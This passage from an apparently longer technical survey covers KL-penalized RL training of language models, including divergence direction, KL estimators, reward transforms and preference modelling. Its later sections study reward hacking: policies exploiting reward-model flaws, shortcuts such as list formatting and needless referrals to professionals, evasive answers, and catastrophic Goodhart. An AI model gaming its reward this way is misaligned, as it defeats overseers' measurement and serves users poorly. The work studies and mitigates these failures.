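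Squared error is symmetric in the policy and the target, so this term has no forward or reverse direction. Li and colleagues chose it because the gradient of forward KL can become very large when the policy gives an answer little probability. They note that squared error approximates KL when the two distributions are close, but in that case the two directions of KL also agree. The target also differs from the filtered model because it ignores the reference model and gives equally rewarded answers equal shares, as MARA's target does.

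The main test gave Qwen2.5-VL-7B images of ten types of hard optimization problem, such as finding a short tour through a set of cities. The quality ratio compares each solution with one from a conventional solver and counts invalid solutions as zero. DMPO scored 43.1% and GRPO scored 38.4%. On a text version, DMPO scored 43.9% and GRPO scored 40.1%. Their average accuracies on six mathematics benchmarks were 44.5% and 42.5%, respectively.

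These gains show that adding the matching term helped, but several details count against explaining them by direction:

- FlowRL, which fits a reward-based target in reverse KL, scored 38.9% on the image problems. This is the nearest thing to a test of direction, but it also differs from DMPO in how it constructs its target and in using no separate GRPO loss.
- The matching term alone scored 38.5%, about the same as GRPO. The gain appeared only when the two were combined.
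- At a temperature of 1/15, DMPO scored 43.1%. At 1/20, which makes the target sharper, it scored 38.2%. The measure of fit was the same, so this drop supports GX-Chen and colleagues' emphasis on the target.
- GRPO's answers shrank from about 600 tokens to under 200 during training, while DMPO's stayed at around 400. Some of the improvement may come from longer reasoning.

Li and colleagues also found lower entropy under DMPO than under GRPO. They interpret this as structured diversity, in which the model commits to individual steps but can follow different strategies. Their evidence for different strategies is indirect. When they kept the best of 16 attempts, the quality ratio was 58.3% for DMPO and 51.9% for GRPO. This suggests that DMPO's extra attempts were more useful, but it doesn't show how many distinct solutions there were.

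### Whether training reaches the target

Dymetman's experiment is small enough to calculate exactly. The outputs are sequences of three digits, each 0, 1 or 2, and a sequence is valid if its first and last digits match. Nine of the 27 sequences are valid, and the reference model produces a valid one about 35% of the time. The trained policy can base each digit only on the one before it, so it cannot reproduce the filtered model. Gradient ascent on the logits maximizes reward minus a reverse KL penalty, with no sampling noise.

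At $\beta = 0.2$, the resulting policy puts 97% of its probability on 000, 111 and 222. At $\beta = 0.1$, it puts 97% on 000 alone. The filtered model gives about 49% to the six valid sequences other than 000, 111 and 222. The best fit to the filtered model in forward KL is much more spread out, but only 39% of its outputs are valid, barely more than the reference model's 35%, because it is too simple to cover all the valid sequences without also producing many invalid ones.

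Dymetman attributes the collapse to the restricted model and the pressure toward validity from a small $\beta$. This explains why the policy stops producing most of the nine valid sequences, but not why it ends up producing only one. A policy that always copies the previous digit can produce 000, 111 and 222 in any proportions and still be valid every time. Producing all three in the reference model's proportions has a smaller KL penalty than always producing 000, so it gives a higher objective at every positive $\beta$. The final collapse onto 000 therefore shows that training failed to find the optimum, even within the restricted set of policies.

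A second run supports the same conclusion. Dymetman removed the restriction so that the policy could represent the filtered model, but training at small $\beta$ still collapsed. Starting from the solution for a moderate $\beta$ greatly reduced the collapse. The target, the KL direction and the set of policies were the same for both starting points, so the difference came from the optimization path.

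The tendency of logit updates to favour common answers, covered earlier, can produce such a path. In the tied example, with a negligible penalty and small steps, the ratio between the correct answers grows from 9 to 1 to about 120 to 1 by the time the wrong answer is down to 1%. A penalty must then restore the rare answer. The slopes of the two penalties with respect to answer $i$'s logit, before multiplying by $\beta$, are

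$$\text{reverse: } \pi_i\left(\ln\frac{\pi_i}{\pi_{\text{ref},i}} - \mathrm{KL}(\pi\,\|\,\pi_{\text{ref}})\right) \qquad\qquad \text{forward: } \pi_i - \pi_{\text{ref},i}$$

Suppose the policy's answers are now 10% wrong, 89.9% common and 0.1% rare. The reverse penalty pulls the rare answer's logit up with a strength of 0.004, compared with 0.029 for the forward penalty. As the rare answer disappears, the reverse pull goes to zero, while the forward pull approaches the answer's reference probability of 0.03. Forward KL can therefore preserve diversity during training, even though it has no advantage in the ratio at the optimum. Sampling weakens this benefit because an answer with a probability of 0.1% appears only about once in a thousand samples and needs a very large update when it does.

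The Lean experiments were also far from their optimum. With a reverse penalty and $\beta = 0.1$, the Gibbs target would raise a problem's pass rate from 1% to 99.6%. The model trained with GRPO at that $\beta$ averaged 60.7% on the test problems. Those problems were new to the model, but the gap is too large for the Gibbs formula to usefully describe the trained model.

Kruszewski and colleagues acknowledge that the divergence could act through the training path or through the best policy a restricted model can represent. They propose testing this by raising $\alpha$ gradually during training. If the final model kept more diversity than one trained at the high value throughout, that would suggest the divergence acts through the training path. They did not run this test, though Dymetman's warm start is a similar experiment on a small scale.

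For right-or-wrong rewards, both sides agree that the KL-penalized target keeps the reference model's proportions among correct answers, and the evidence suggests that training often misses this target. For graded rewards and a small $\beta$, GX-Chen and colleagues are right that the target itself can be narrow. When it is, even training that reaches the target loses the other good answers.

### When the code uses a different divergence

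All of this assumes that the code penalizes the divergence the developer intended, but *On a few pitfalls in KL divergence gradient estimation for RL* (Tang and Munos, 2025) shows that it often does not.

There are too many possible answers to sum over, so software estimates reverse KL from answers sampled from the policy. Three common estimators are often called k1, k2 and k3. Practitioners often add one of them to the loss and use automatic differentiation to compute the gradient.

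| Estimator | Formula for a sampled answer | Average value | Average gradient when used as a loss |
|---|---|---|---|
| k1 | $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})$ | Reverse KL | Zero |
| k2 | $\frac{1}{2}\left(\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})\right)^2$ | Close to reverse KL when the policies are close | Gradient of reverse KL |
| k3 | $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}}) + \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi - 1$ | Reverse KL | Gradient of forward KL |

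An estimator of reverse KL can have the right average value but the wrong gradient. Changing the policy changes both the log-ratio of each answer and how often each answer occurs. Automatic differentiation treats the sampled answers as fixed, so it misses the change in how often they occur.

For k1, the gradient for a sampled answer is $\nabla \ln \pi(y)$, which averages to zero because probabilities sum to one. The penalty then adds noise and no regularization. For k3, the gradient is $(1 - \pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi)\,\nabla \ln \pi$. Averaging over the policy removes the first part and leaves

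$$-\sum_y \pi_{\text{ref}}(y)\,\nabla \ln \pi(y) = \nabla\,\mathrm{KL}(\pi_{\text{ref}} \,\|\, \pi)$$

which is the gradient of forward KL. (Tang and Munos call this direction "reverse".) For k2, the gradient is $\ln(\pi/\pi_{\text{ref}})\,\nabla \ln \pi$, whose average is exactly the gradient of reverse KL, even though k2 is a biased estimate of its value.

The regularization from k3 comes entirely from the term $\pi_{\text{ref}}/\pi - 1$, which is included to reduce noise. Multiplying that term by a constant leaves the estimator's average value unchanged but multiplies its average gradient by that constant. Two estimators with the same average value can therefore impose penalties of different strengths. Developers can avoid this problem by using k2 as the loss, or by subtracting $\beta$ times k1 from the reward and treating that penalty as fixed when they compute the policy gradient.

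Putting k3 in the loss changes the objective, so that training aims at the forward-penalized optimum. In the tied example with $\beta = 0.1$, this raises the share of wrong answers from 0.01% to 6.8%, though the correct answers stay in a 9 to 1 ratio. Tang and Munos confirmed the change of optimum in a simulation with 100 possible answers, where the policy trained with k3 in the loss approached the forward-penalized optimum and stayed away from the Gibbs target.

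The published pseudocode for GRPO puts the k3 estimator in the loss. A run that follows it with a positive $\beta$ therefore has a forward KL penalty, at least when each answer is treated as a single choice. This complicates the claim that GRPO collapses because it minimizes reverse KL. Li et al. and Kruszewski et al. both used $\beta = 0$ in their main GRPO baselines, so those baselines had no KL penalty in either direction.

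The error matters little when the policy stays near the reference model, because forward and reverse KL are then almost equal. Tang and Munos trained an 8-billion-parameter Llama model on mathematics problems with $\beta = 0.001$. The k3 loss and the correct gradient produced similar trade-offs between reward and KL. The k1 loss resulted in the most KL for a given reward, as expected, because its penalty has no effect.

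They then trained the 8-billion-parameter model to imitate a 70-billion-parameter one by minimizing reverse KL alone. In this setup, the two policies started much further apart. The correct token-level gradient steadily reduced the divergence, while the k3 loss made little progress. A gradient that also accounted for each token's effect on later tokens reduced the divergence even faster.

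## Rescaling and reshaping the reward

Developers often rescale, shift, clip or otherwise reshape a reward before they train on it. Whether such a change matters depends on which behaviour we ask about. In an earlier example, lowering one answer's reward did not change which answer was best, but it reversed the ranking of two other policies.

### Which rewards count as the same

Skalse and colleagues define invariance relative to an object computed from the reward, and they also compare these objects. Rewards that determine the same object form a group, and the larger the groups, the more ambiguity about the reward the object tolerates. An object $f$ is "no more ambiguous" than an object $g$ if any two rewards that agree on $f$ also agree on $g$, so knowing $f$ is enough to work out $g$.

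This table orders four objects for a single prompt. Each object stays the same under the change listed in its row and under every change listed in the rows above it.

| Object | Change to the reward that leaves it the same |
|---|---|
| Optimum under a KL penalty with fixed $\beta$ | Adding a constant |
| Ranking of all policies by expected reward | Multiplying by a positive constant |
| Output of best-of-n | Any strictly increasing transform |
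| Set of optimal policies | Any change that keeps the same answers on top |

The first row follows from the Gibbs target. The log-ratio of the optimum to the reference model is $r/\beta$ plus a constant, so the optimum determines every difference between rewards. Doubling the reward therefore changes the optimum unless $\beta$ doubles too.

Adding a different constant to the rewards on each prompt doesn't change how policies rank, but multiplying them by a different factor on each prompt can. Suppose one policy has expected rewards of 0.9 and 0.2 on two equally common prompts, and another has 0.5 on both. The first policy averages 0.55 and the second 0.50. If we triple the rewards on the second prompt only, the first policy averages 0.75 and the second 1.00, so the ranking reverses. GRPO's division by the group's standard deviation can have this effect, because it gives each prompt its own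 multiplier.

### Potential shaping

Some rewards arrive partway through an answer, for instance as partial credit for a promising first step. Potential shaping adds such credit without changing which policies are better. It gives every state $s$, here the prompt plus the text so far, a number $\Phi(s)$ called the potential, which is zero once the answer is complete. A step from $s$ to $s'$ then earns an extra

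$$\gamma\,\Phi(s') - \Phi(s)$$

where $\gamma$ is the discount on later rewards, or 1 if there is no discounting.

Suppose a model can open a proof in a standard way, which succeeds 40% of the time, or an unusual way, which succeeds 60% of the time. A correct proof receives a reward of 1. If a developer adds a bonus of 0.5 for the standard opening, its expected reward rises to 0.9 while the unusual one stays at 0.6, so the standard opening becomes optimal. Suppose the developer instead uses potential shaping, with $\Phi$ equal to 0.5 after the standard opening and zero elsewhere. The model still receives 0.5 for the opening, but it loses 0.5 when it completes the proof, whether or not the proof is correct. The expected rewards of the two openings therefore stay at 0.4 and 0.6.

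Without discounting, the shaping terms cancel along any answer and leave only $-\Phi$ of the prompt, so every answer to a prompt gains or loses the same amount. Adding a constant to the reward for each prompt is the simplest case of potential shaping, in which the whole answer is one step. Shaping also lowers the value of every action in a state by the same $\Phi(s)$, so the advantages don't change. An update computed from exact advantages doesn't change either, although sampled updates can become more or less noisy.

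For tasks with many steps, Skalse and Abate (2024) prove in *Partial Identifiability and Misspecification in Inverse Reinforcement Learning* that two rewards rank all policies identically exactly when they differ by potential shaping, positive scaling and a redistribution of reward among an action's possible results that keeps the average reward the same. In text generation, the chosen token determines the next state, so the redistribution has no practical effect. Shaping and redistribution also preserve the optimal policy under an objective with an entropy bonus, but scaling does not. Without the bonus, many more changes to the reward preserve the set of optimal policies. Except in a problem with one state and two actions, some rewards share all their optimal policies and still rank other policies differently. Skalse and colleagues recommend preserving the whole ranking because reinforcement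 learning often stops short of an optimum.

Two sets of rewards can be numerically close and still rank policies in opposite orders, as 0, 0.0006 and 0.001 and their negatives do. Skalse and Abate therefore remove shaping and scale before measuring the distance between rewards, and they prove that this distance bounds the worst loss from optimizing one reward in place of the other. On one such measure, which runs from 0 to 1, rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1 are at distance 0 from the same rewards multiplied by 100, 0.14 from their squares, and 1 from their negatives.

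### The same order with different spacing

A prompt might have a worst, a middle and a best answer, with rewards of 0, 0.6 and 1. A policy that always gives the middle answer averages 0.6, and one that gives the worst or best answer with equal probability averages 0.5. If the rewards are squared, the first policy averages 0.36 and the second still averages 0.5, so the ranking of the two policies reverses even though the best answer is the same.

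The next table adds the other readings of "incentivizes". The current policy is the reference model, which gives the three answers 30%, 60% and 10% of the time, and $\beta = 0.2$. The last column shows the change in the log-ratio of the best answer to the middle one per unit of plain gradient ascent on the logits. It omits the penalty because the penalty's gradient is zero at the reference model.

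| Reward used | Middle against gamble | Middle at penalized optimum | Best at penalized optimum | Change in log-ratio |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| $r$ | 0.60 to 0.50 | 44% | 55% | −0.030 |
| $r + 5$ | 5.60 to 5.50 | 44% | 55% | −0.030 |
| $2r$ | 1.20 to 1.00 | 10% | 90% | −0.060 |
| $r^2$ | 0.36 to 0.50 | 19% | 79% | +0.042 |
| $\sqrt{r}$ | 0.77 to 0.50 | 66% | 34% | −0.082 |

Without a penalty, always giving the best answer is optimal in every row. With the penalty, the optimal policy most often gives the best answer under $r$ and the middle answer under $\sqrt{r}$. Squaring the reward also changes the sign of the update. The claim that training "favours the safe answer" can therefore be true for one reward and false for another, even when both rank the three answers in the same order.

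A similar choice can determine which divergence training minimizes. *Right in the Right Way* (2026) rewards a model for resembling human demonstrations, as judged by a classifier. Let $D$ be the classifier's probability that an answer is a demonstration. For an ideal classifier, $D/(1-D)$ is the answer's probability among demonstrations divided by its probability under the policy. Training with a reward of $\ln\frac{D}{1-D}$ minimizes reverse KL, while $\sqrt{D/(1-D)}$ minimizes the squared Hellinger distance and $D$ minimizes the Vincze–Le Cam divergence. All three rewards increase with $D$, but they differ greatly for answers unlike the demonstrations. An answer 100 times rarer among demonstrations than under the policy gets −4.6 from the logarithm, 0.1 from the square root and 0.01 from $D$. A policy that matches the demonstrations exactly is optimal for all three rewards, but adding a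 reward for correctness to the objective can make their optimal policies differ.

### What preference data leave open

Reward models usually learn from comparisons, in which raters see two answers to a prompt and choose one. Most developers assume the Bradley–Terry model:

$$P(y_1 \text{ beats } y_2) = \sigma\big(r(x,y_1) - r(x,y_2)\big), \qquad \sigma(t) = \frac{1}{1+e^{-t}}$$

The predictions depend only on the difference between rewards, so adding any amount $C(x)$ to all the rewards for a prompt leaves the predictions unchanged. It also leaves the penalized optimum unchanged. But it does matter when the rewards go through a nonlinear transform, because the transform's effect depends on where zero is.

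If raters follow this model exactly and compare every pair many times, the data determine the differences in reward between answers. An answer that wins 73% of the time has a reward one unit higher than its competitor. Skalse and colleagues point out that noisy raters therefore reveal more about the reward than perfectly consistent ones. A rater who always chooses the better answer reveals only the order. The sizes of the differences are inferred from how often raters choose the worse answer, and they are correct only if the raters' errors have the assumed form. Suppose one answer beats a baseline 75% of the time and another beats it 99% of the time. Under Bradley–Terry, the stronger answer is 4.2 times as far above the baseline as the weaker one. If we replace the sigmoid with the cumulative normal distribution, the factor is 3.4.

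Even a correct reward difference measures how reliably people choose, not how much they gain. Raters might prefer an answer without a typo 95% of the time, and an answer with a safe drug dose over one with a dangerous dose 95% of the time. The Bradley–Terry rewards differ by 2.9 in both cases. *Beyond Ordinal Preferences* (2025) makes this objection and adds that real datasets usually contain only one comparison per pair, which is not enough to estimate a frequency. It also reports that Bradley–Terry rewards poorly predicted the preference strengths that raters gave directly.

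Choices between gambles, which ordinary preference datasets do not include, would determine the relative spacing of the rewards. A rater who is indifferent between the middle answer and a 60% chance of the best answer (with the worst answer otherwise) values the middle answer at 0.6 on a scale where the worst answer is 0 and the best is 1. Skalse and colleagues show that complete preferences of this kind determine each answer's total reward up to a positive multiplier and an added constant.

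Disagreement between users creates a separate problem that more data cannot solve. Gölz, Haghtalab and Yang (2025), in *Distortion of AI Alignment*, suppose that each user follows a Bradley–Terry model with their own utilities between 0 and 1, multiplied by a factor that sets how reliably users choose the answer they value more. We can illustrate the construction behind their lower bound with numbers. With a factor of 10, let 4.8% of users value answer A at 1 and everything else at 0, while the rest value A at 0 and every other answer at 0.01. A then wins about half its comparisons, because the sigmoid flattens and the minority's strong preference counts for little more than a moderate one. A single Bradley–Terry model fitted to all the comparisons therefore gives every answer about the same reward, even though A's average utility is about five times that of any other answer.

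Gölz and colleagues prove that, with one comparison per user, no method can guarantee a smaller loss. Standard reinforcement learning from human feedback can do worse. Its worst-case loss grows at least exponentially with the discrimination factor if the policy must stay within a fixed KL divergence of the reference model. Nash learning from human feedback achieves the best possible guarantee. It seeks a policy that no other allowed policy beats more than half the time.

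### The log-sigmoid transform

Since preference data leave the useful spacing open, a developer has to choose one. Wang, Nagpal and colleagues (2024), in *Transforming and Combining Rewards for Aligning Large Language Models*, derived a choice from a definition of success. They call an answer good if raters would prefer it to a reference answer for the same prompt, and they want a model that samples answers as if on condition that they are good:

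$$\pi_{\text{target}}(y \mid x) \propto \pi_{\text{ref}}(y \mid x)\; P(\text{good} \mid x, y)^{1/\beta}$$

The Gibbs target for a transformed reward $u$ is proportional to $\pi_{\text{ref}}\,e^{u/\beta}$. The two expressions agree if $u = \ln P(\text{good} \mid x,y)$. Under Bradley–Terry, the probability that an answer beats the reference answer is $\sigma(r - r^*)$, where $r^*$ is the reference answer's reward. Therefore

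$$u(x,y) = \ln \sigma\big(r(x,y) - r^*(x)\big)$$

Subtracting $r^*$ also removes the unknown constant $C(x)$, since both rewards contain it.

If two answers beat the reference answer with probabilities of 0.99 and 0.999, their raw rewards differ by 2.3. At $\beta = 1$, training on the raw reward therefore multiplies the relative probability of the better answer by $e^{2.3} \approx 10$, while training on the transformed reward multiplies it by $0.999/0.99 \approx 1.01$. Wang and colleagues doubt that people would see much difference between these answers, or that a learned reward model can reliably tell them apart. The two rewards have similar effects on poor answers. If the probabilities are 0.01 and 0.1, the relative probability of the better answer is multiplied by 11 with the raw reward and by 10 with the transformed one.

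In this derivation, the spacing depends on the choice of reference answer, so a different reference answer gives a different objective. The derivation doesn't show how much people value each answer. For harmlessness, Wang and colleagues used variations on "I can't answer that" as reference answers. For helpfulness, they set $r^*$ at the estimated 85th percentile of the starting model's rewards for each prompt.

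They trained a small PaLM 2 model with PPO, using reward models with 220 million parameters, and repeated the training at several KL penalty strengths. To detect reward hacking, they evaluated the results with a larger reward model and a prompted language model, neither of which was used in training. The transformed reward did better under both evaluators at every KL distance from the starting model. At similar KL distances, training on it produced fewer answers with very low rewards and fewer with very high ones. It also curbed two shortcuts that models trained on raw rewards had exploited: formatting answers as lists, and telling users to consult a doctor, therapist or other professional.

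Neither half of the transform helped on its own. Subtracting $r^*$ made no difference to performance, as expected, since per-prompt constants don't change the penalized optimum. Applying the log-sigmoid without centering hurt performance. It uses zero as the reference level for every prompt, but zero has no meaning in a Bradley–Terry reward.

The transform also changes how rewards combine. Suppose one answer has a 0.9 chance of beating the reference answer on helpfulness and the same chance on harmlessness, while another answer's chances are 0.45 and 0.99. Their raw rewards add up to the same total. At $\beta = 1$, the transform makes the balanced answer 1.8 times as probable relative to the other, because adding logarithms multiplies the two chances. (This assumes that judgements of the two qualities are independent for a given answer.) Applying an increasing transform to each reward can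 thus change how answers rank by total reward, which may change even the unpenalized optimum.

### Later transforms

In *Reward Shaping to Mitigate Reward Hacking in RLHF*, Fu, Zhao and colleagues (2025) drop the logarithm and use $\sigma(r - r^*)$, averaged over one or more reference answers. This reward, which they call Preference as Reward (PAR), stays between 0 and 1, whereas the log-sigmoid is bounded above but not below. They argue that very large rewards destabilize the critic, the network that PPO uses to predict future reward. They trained Gemma2-2B with PPO for one pass over a preference dataset and compared the results with the supervised model they started from, on a benchmark that corrects for answer length.

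| Reward given to PPO | Win rate against starting model |
|---|---|
| Raw | 0.1% |
| Standardized by running mean and standard deviation | 0.03% |
| Clipped around the running mean | 0.0% |
| Log-sigmoid, centered | 47.6% |
| Rescaled by running minimum and maximum | 67.0% |
| Sigmoid, centered (PAR) | 70.8% |

PAR's lead over the log-sigmoid does not establish that its shape is better, because the comparison used one KL coefficient for all methods and so mixed the effects of shape and scale. The sigmoid's slope never exceeds 1/4, so PAR shrinks every reward difference at least fourfold, while the log-sigmoid's slope is close to 1 for poor answers. Rescaling by the minimum and maximum barely changes the reward's shape, yet it came within four points of PAR. If those two numbers were fixed, this rescaling would be a shift and a multiplication, equivalent to training on the raw reward with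 a different $\beta$. Fu and colleagues also found that raising the coefficient from 0.01 to 0.1 improved the win rate with the raw reward. Wang and colleagues avoided this problem by varying the strength of the penalty and comparing models at the same KL distance.

In further tests on four base models, PAR prevented severe collapses with PPO on Gemma2-9B and Llama3.1-8B, but made little difference on Qwen3-4B, where the raw reward caused no obvious collapse. The benefit was also smaller with GRPO, which Fu and colleagues attribute to GRPO's lack of a critic. Scale could be part of the explanation, because GRPO divides by the standard deviation, which cancels any rescaling within a group. Fu and colleagues also report that PAR has only a limited effect on the best checkpoint of a run. Its main advantage is that a good model stays good for longer, which gives the developer more time to stop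 training.

A bounded reward can also stall learning. *SHIFT* (2026), which fine-tunes video models, tried applying a sigmoid to a classifier's output and found that most rewards were near 0 or 1. Advantages within a group almost vanished, so the method uses the raw output and clips the advantages instead. The sigmoid was not centered, and Fu and colleagues likewise found that uncentered versions performed worse.

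*Utility-inspired Reward Transformations Improve Reinforcement Learning Training of Language Models* (Maura-Rivero, Nagpal and colleagues, 2025) takes its transform from economics, where a curve that flattens as consumption grows represents diminishing returns and risk aversion. The version the paper selected doubles rewards below zero and replaces a reward $r$ above zero with $\ln(r+1)$. Raising the original reward from −2 to −1 then raises the transformed reward by 2, while raising it from 1 to 2 adds 0.41. Unlike the sigmoid and the log-sigmoid, this curve has no upper bound.

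One experiment changed the harmlessness reward of a Gemma 2B model, flattening it above zero and doubling its weight below zero, and left the helpfulness reward alone. A larger model judged the new answers less harmful in 75% of the comparisons that were not ties, and more helpful in 52%. Removing the flattening changed little. Removing the double weight slightly reduced harmlessness and badly reduced helpfulness, because the model started to evade questions. That is odd, since a weaker penalty for harm ought to make evasion less attractive.

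All of these transforms act only on answers the model samples. *Reducing the Probability of Undesirable Outputs in Language Models Using Probabilistic Inference* (2025) tests a transform that lowers already low rewards and leaves high ones nearly unchanged. According to the paper, the model stops sampling bad outputs as training makes them rare, so lowering their reward further has no effect.

### Best-of-n and the order of rewards

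Best-of-n samples $n$ answers and keeps the one with the highest reward. It only compares rewards, so a strictly increasing transform of the reward cannot change which answer it keeps.

With the 30%, 60% and 10% reference model from above and $n = 4$, best-of-n returns the worst answer only if all four samples are the worst answer, which has a probability of $0.3^4 = 0.8\%$. It returns the best answer if at least one sample is the best answer, which has a probability of $1 - 0.9^4 = 34.4\%$. The middle answer has the remaining 64.8%. These probabilities are the same whether the reward is $r$, $r^2$, $\sqrt{r}$ or the log-sigmoid of $r$.

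Suppose that 1% of the reference model's answers exploit a flaw in the reward model, and the other 99% are honest. The reward model assigns the exploiting answers a 0.999 probability of beating a reference answer, and the honest answers a probability of 0.99. The transform greatly changes the penalized optimum but does not affect best-of-n.

| Procedure | Exploits with raw reward | Exploits with log-sigmoid reward |
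|---|---|---|
| Penalized optimum, $\beta = 1$ | 9.3% | 1.0% |
| Penalized optimum, $\beta = 0.1$ | nearly 100% | 1.1% |
| Best-of-100 | 63.4% | 63.4% |

Best-of-n picks the highest-scoring answer whatever its margin, so an extreme score from heavy-tailed reward error helps an exploit no more than a narrow lead would. Strictly increasing transforms preserve the ranking, so they can't move the exploit out of first place. A hard ceiling can, because it isn't strictly increasing. If the exploits and the honest answers all reach the ceiling, they tie, and random tie-breaking brings exploits back to 1% of selections. The ceiling also means that best-of-n no longer favors excellent honest answers over good ones.

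Combining several rewards is the other exception. Wang and colleagues ranked best-of-n answers by the sum of a helpfulness reward and a harmlessness reward, and found that log-sigmoid transforms improved the results. Transforming each reward before adding them can change how the answers rank. Best-of-n has no training step, so this gain cannot come from easier optimization.

### InfAlign and calibrated rewards

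If only the order of rewards is trustworthy, a developer can discard the spacing before training. Balashankar, Sun and colleagues (2025), in *InfAlign*, replace each reward with the answer's win rate against the reference model:

$$C(x,y) = P\big(r(x,y) > r(x,z)\big) + \tfrac{1}{2}\,P\big(r(x,y) = r(x,z)\big), \qquad z \sim \pi_{\text{ref}}(\cdot \mid x)$$

They call this the calibrated reward. In the running example, the worst answer ties with 30% of the reference model's answers and beats none, so it gets 0.15. The middle answer gets 0.60 and the best answer 0.95. Since $C$ depends only on comparisons, $r$, $r^2$ and $\sqrt{r}$ all give the same values, and so does any later step that uses $r$ only through $C$. PAR, by contrast, averages the reward model's predicted chances of winning, so multiplying $r$ by a constant changes its rewards.

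The spacing between rewards now depends on the reference model. With calibrated rewards of 0.15, 0.60 and 0.95, "always the middle answer" beats the even gamble by 0.60 to 0.55. If the reference model gave the three answers 10%, 20% and 70% of the time, the calibrated rewards would be 0.05, 0.20 and 0.65, and the gamble would win by 0.35 to 0.20. Calibration is still clearly justified, because a policy's average calibrated reward is its win rate against the reference model. $C$ is therefore the right reward for a developer who wants the highest win rate for a given KL penalty.

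Calibration also puts prompts on a common scale. Balashankar and colleagues compared a reward model's scores with the ranks of 100 answers to each of ten prompts, and the relation between score and rank varied considerably from prompt to prompt. A single $\beta$ therefore applies different pressure to different prompts. If ties are negligible, $C$ is uniformly distributed between 0 and 1 for the reference model's answers, whatever the prompt or reward model. The normalizing constant of the Gibbs target is then

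$$Z = \int_0^1 e^{u/\beta}\,du = \beta\,\big(e^{1/\beta} - 1\big)$$

At $\beta = 0.1$, the optimum has a win rate of 90% and a KL divergence of 1.3 nats on every prompt. *Quantile Reward Policy Optimization* (2025) presents a training method that uses rewards of this kind and can compute $Z$ exactly for them.

Best-of-n fits the same framework. When ties are negligible, it returns an answer with probability $n\,\pi_{\text{ref}}\,C^{\,n-1}$, which is the Gibbs target for the reward $\ln C$ with $\beta = 1/(n-1)$. Best-of-4, for example, is the optimum of a KL-penalized objective with $\beta = 1/3$. Strictly increasing transforms of $r$ don't change $C$, so they don't change this objective.

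InfAlign mainly aims to train a model for the way people will use it. If a developer plans to deploy the model with best-of-4, the relevant measure is the win rate after both models have used best-of-4. Balashankar and colleagues prove that, for any such procedure, the policy with the best trade-off between this win rate and KL is the optimum of the usual penalized objective with some transformed reward. The ideal transform is hard to compute for a real model, so they use simple exponentials of the calibrated reward $u$. For best-of-4 they use $e^{10u}$. Its slope at $u = 0.95$ is 90 times its slope at $u = 0.5$, so training concentrates on producing some excellent answers. For an attacker who samples repeatedly and keeps the most harmful answer, they use $-e^{-10u}$, which is steepest where $u$ is lowest, so training concentrates on removing the worst answers.

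The experiments used a PaLM 2 model, 100 reference answers per prompt and a range of KL strengths, with a larger model as judge. Compared with the best alternative method, the method improved best-of-4 win rates by up to 3% on helpfulness and 8% on summarization, and improved the win rate on harmlessness by up to 5% when an adversary keeps the worst answer. Training on the calibrated reward with no further transform also matched or beat other methods on the ordinary win rate.

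Balashankar and colleagues found that calibration reduced reward hacking, even though an exploit that outranks every honest answer still gets the highest calibrated reward. The exploit's advantage is limited because the calibrated reward cannot exceed 1. At $\beta = 0.1$, training multiplies the exploit's probability by at most 2.7 relative to an honest answer with a calibrated reward of 0.9. Using only 100 reference answers per prompt also limits its advantage. The estimated reward is no longer strictly increasing in $r$, so an exploit and an excellent honest answer that both beat all 100 receive the same score. The exponential for best-of-4 should weaken the protection from the cap, because it stretches the top of the scale.

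## Reward hacking and the measure of distance from the starting model

Developers penalize a policy for moving away from the reference model partly to limit reward hacking. A reward model learns from answers like those the reference model gives, so its scores should be most reliable when the policy's answers stay similar. But a policy can be close to the reference model by one measure and far from it by another, and the scale of the reward determines whether the reward gained by moving a given distance exceeds the penalty.

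### A rare output with a very large reward

Suppose the reference model gives one particular output, an exploit, with a probability of one in a million. A new policy gives it once in a thousand times and shrinks all other probabilities in proportion. The KL divergence from the reference model is

$$0.001 \ln\frac{0.001}{0.000001} + 0.999 \ln\frac{0.999}{0.999999} \approx 0.0059 \text{ nats}$$

If the exploit has a reward of one million and every other output has a reward of 1, this change adds about 1,000 to the expected reward. The new policy therefore scores higher than the reference model on the KL-penalized objective unless $\beta$ exceeds about 170,000.

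Replacing each reward with its logarithm changes the objective. The exploit's reward becomes 13.8 and the others become 0, so the same change in the policy adds only 0.014 to the expected reward. The KL divergence is still 0.0059, because it depends only on the probabilities. A $\beta$ above 2.3 is now enough for the policy change to lower the objective.

With the logarithm, the policy can thus no longer make an enormous gain in reward while its KL stays near zero. The exploit still has the highest reward, so a weak penalty still leads to it. The Gibbs target gives the exploit a probability of about one in a thousand at $\beta = 2$, one half at $\beta = 1$, and nearly one at $\beta = 0.1$.

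Compressing the reward can also do harm when the extreme values are real. *Catastrophic Goodhart* (Kwa, Thomas and Garriga-Alonso, 2024) gives the example of an agent that trades stocks. Financial returns include rare, very large gains and losses, and an agent whose reward compresses them into a narrow range has no incentive to take them into account.

### Heavy and light tails

Kwa and colleagues write the measured reward as $U = V + X$, where $V$ is the true utility of an answer and $X$ is the error. A distribution is heavy-tailed if the probability of exceeding $x$ shrinks more slowly than any exponential function of $x$. Otherwise it is light-tailed.

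Their theorem for heavy tails generalizes the exploit example. If the reward is heavy-tailed under the reference model, some policies have an expected reward as high as we like and a KL divergence as close to zero as we like. To construct one, choose a threshold $t$ and raise the probability of a reward above $t$ to $c/t$. This adds at least about $c$ to the expected reward, and it costs roughly

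$$\frac{c}{t}\,\ln\frac{c/t}{P(U > t)}$$

Suppose $P(U > t) = t^{-3}$ and $c = 100$. The KL divergence from the starting model is about 0.003 nats with a threshold of one million, and less than 0.00001 nats with a threshold of one billion. If instead $P(U > t) = e^{-t}$, the KL divergence is about 100 nats at both thresholds. The exponential case is typical of light tails. By the theorem for light tails, a limit on the KL divergence also limits the expected reward, and the gain in expected reward goes to zero as the KL divergence does.

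Together, these results imply that if utility is light-tailed but the error makes the measured reward heavy-tailed, some policies have an enormous measured reward, a tiny KL divergence and hardly more utility than the reference model. Kwa and colleagues call this "catastrophic Goodhart", after Goodhart's law that a measure stops being a good measure once it becomes a target.

The penalized objective incentivizes such policies at every $\beta$ on the ranking reading, since it ranks them above the reference model. The optimum reading doesn't apply, because the objective has no upper limit and so no optimum. The theorem also doesn't show that training would find these policies. Kwa and colleagues think reward and KL would more likely both grow during training, in which case utility might grow too. A real language model also has finitely many outputs of limited length, so its rewards are bounded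 and can only be approximately heavy-tailed.

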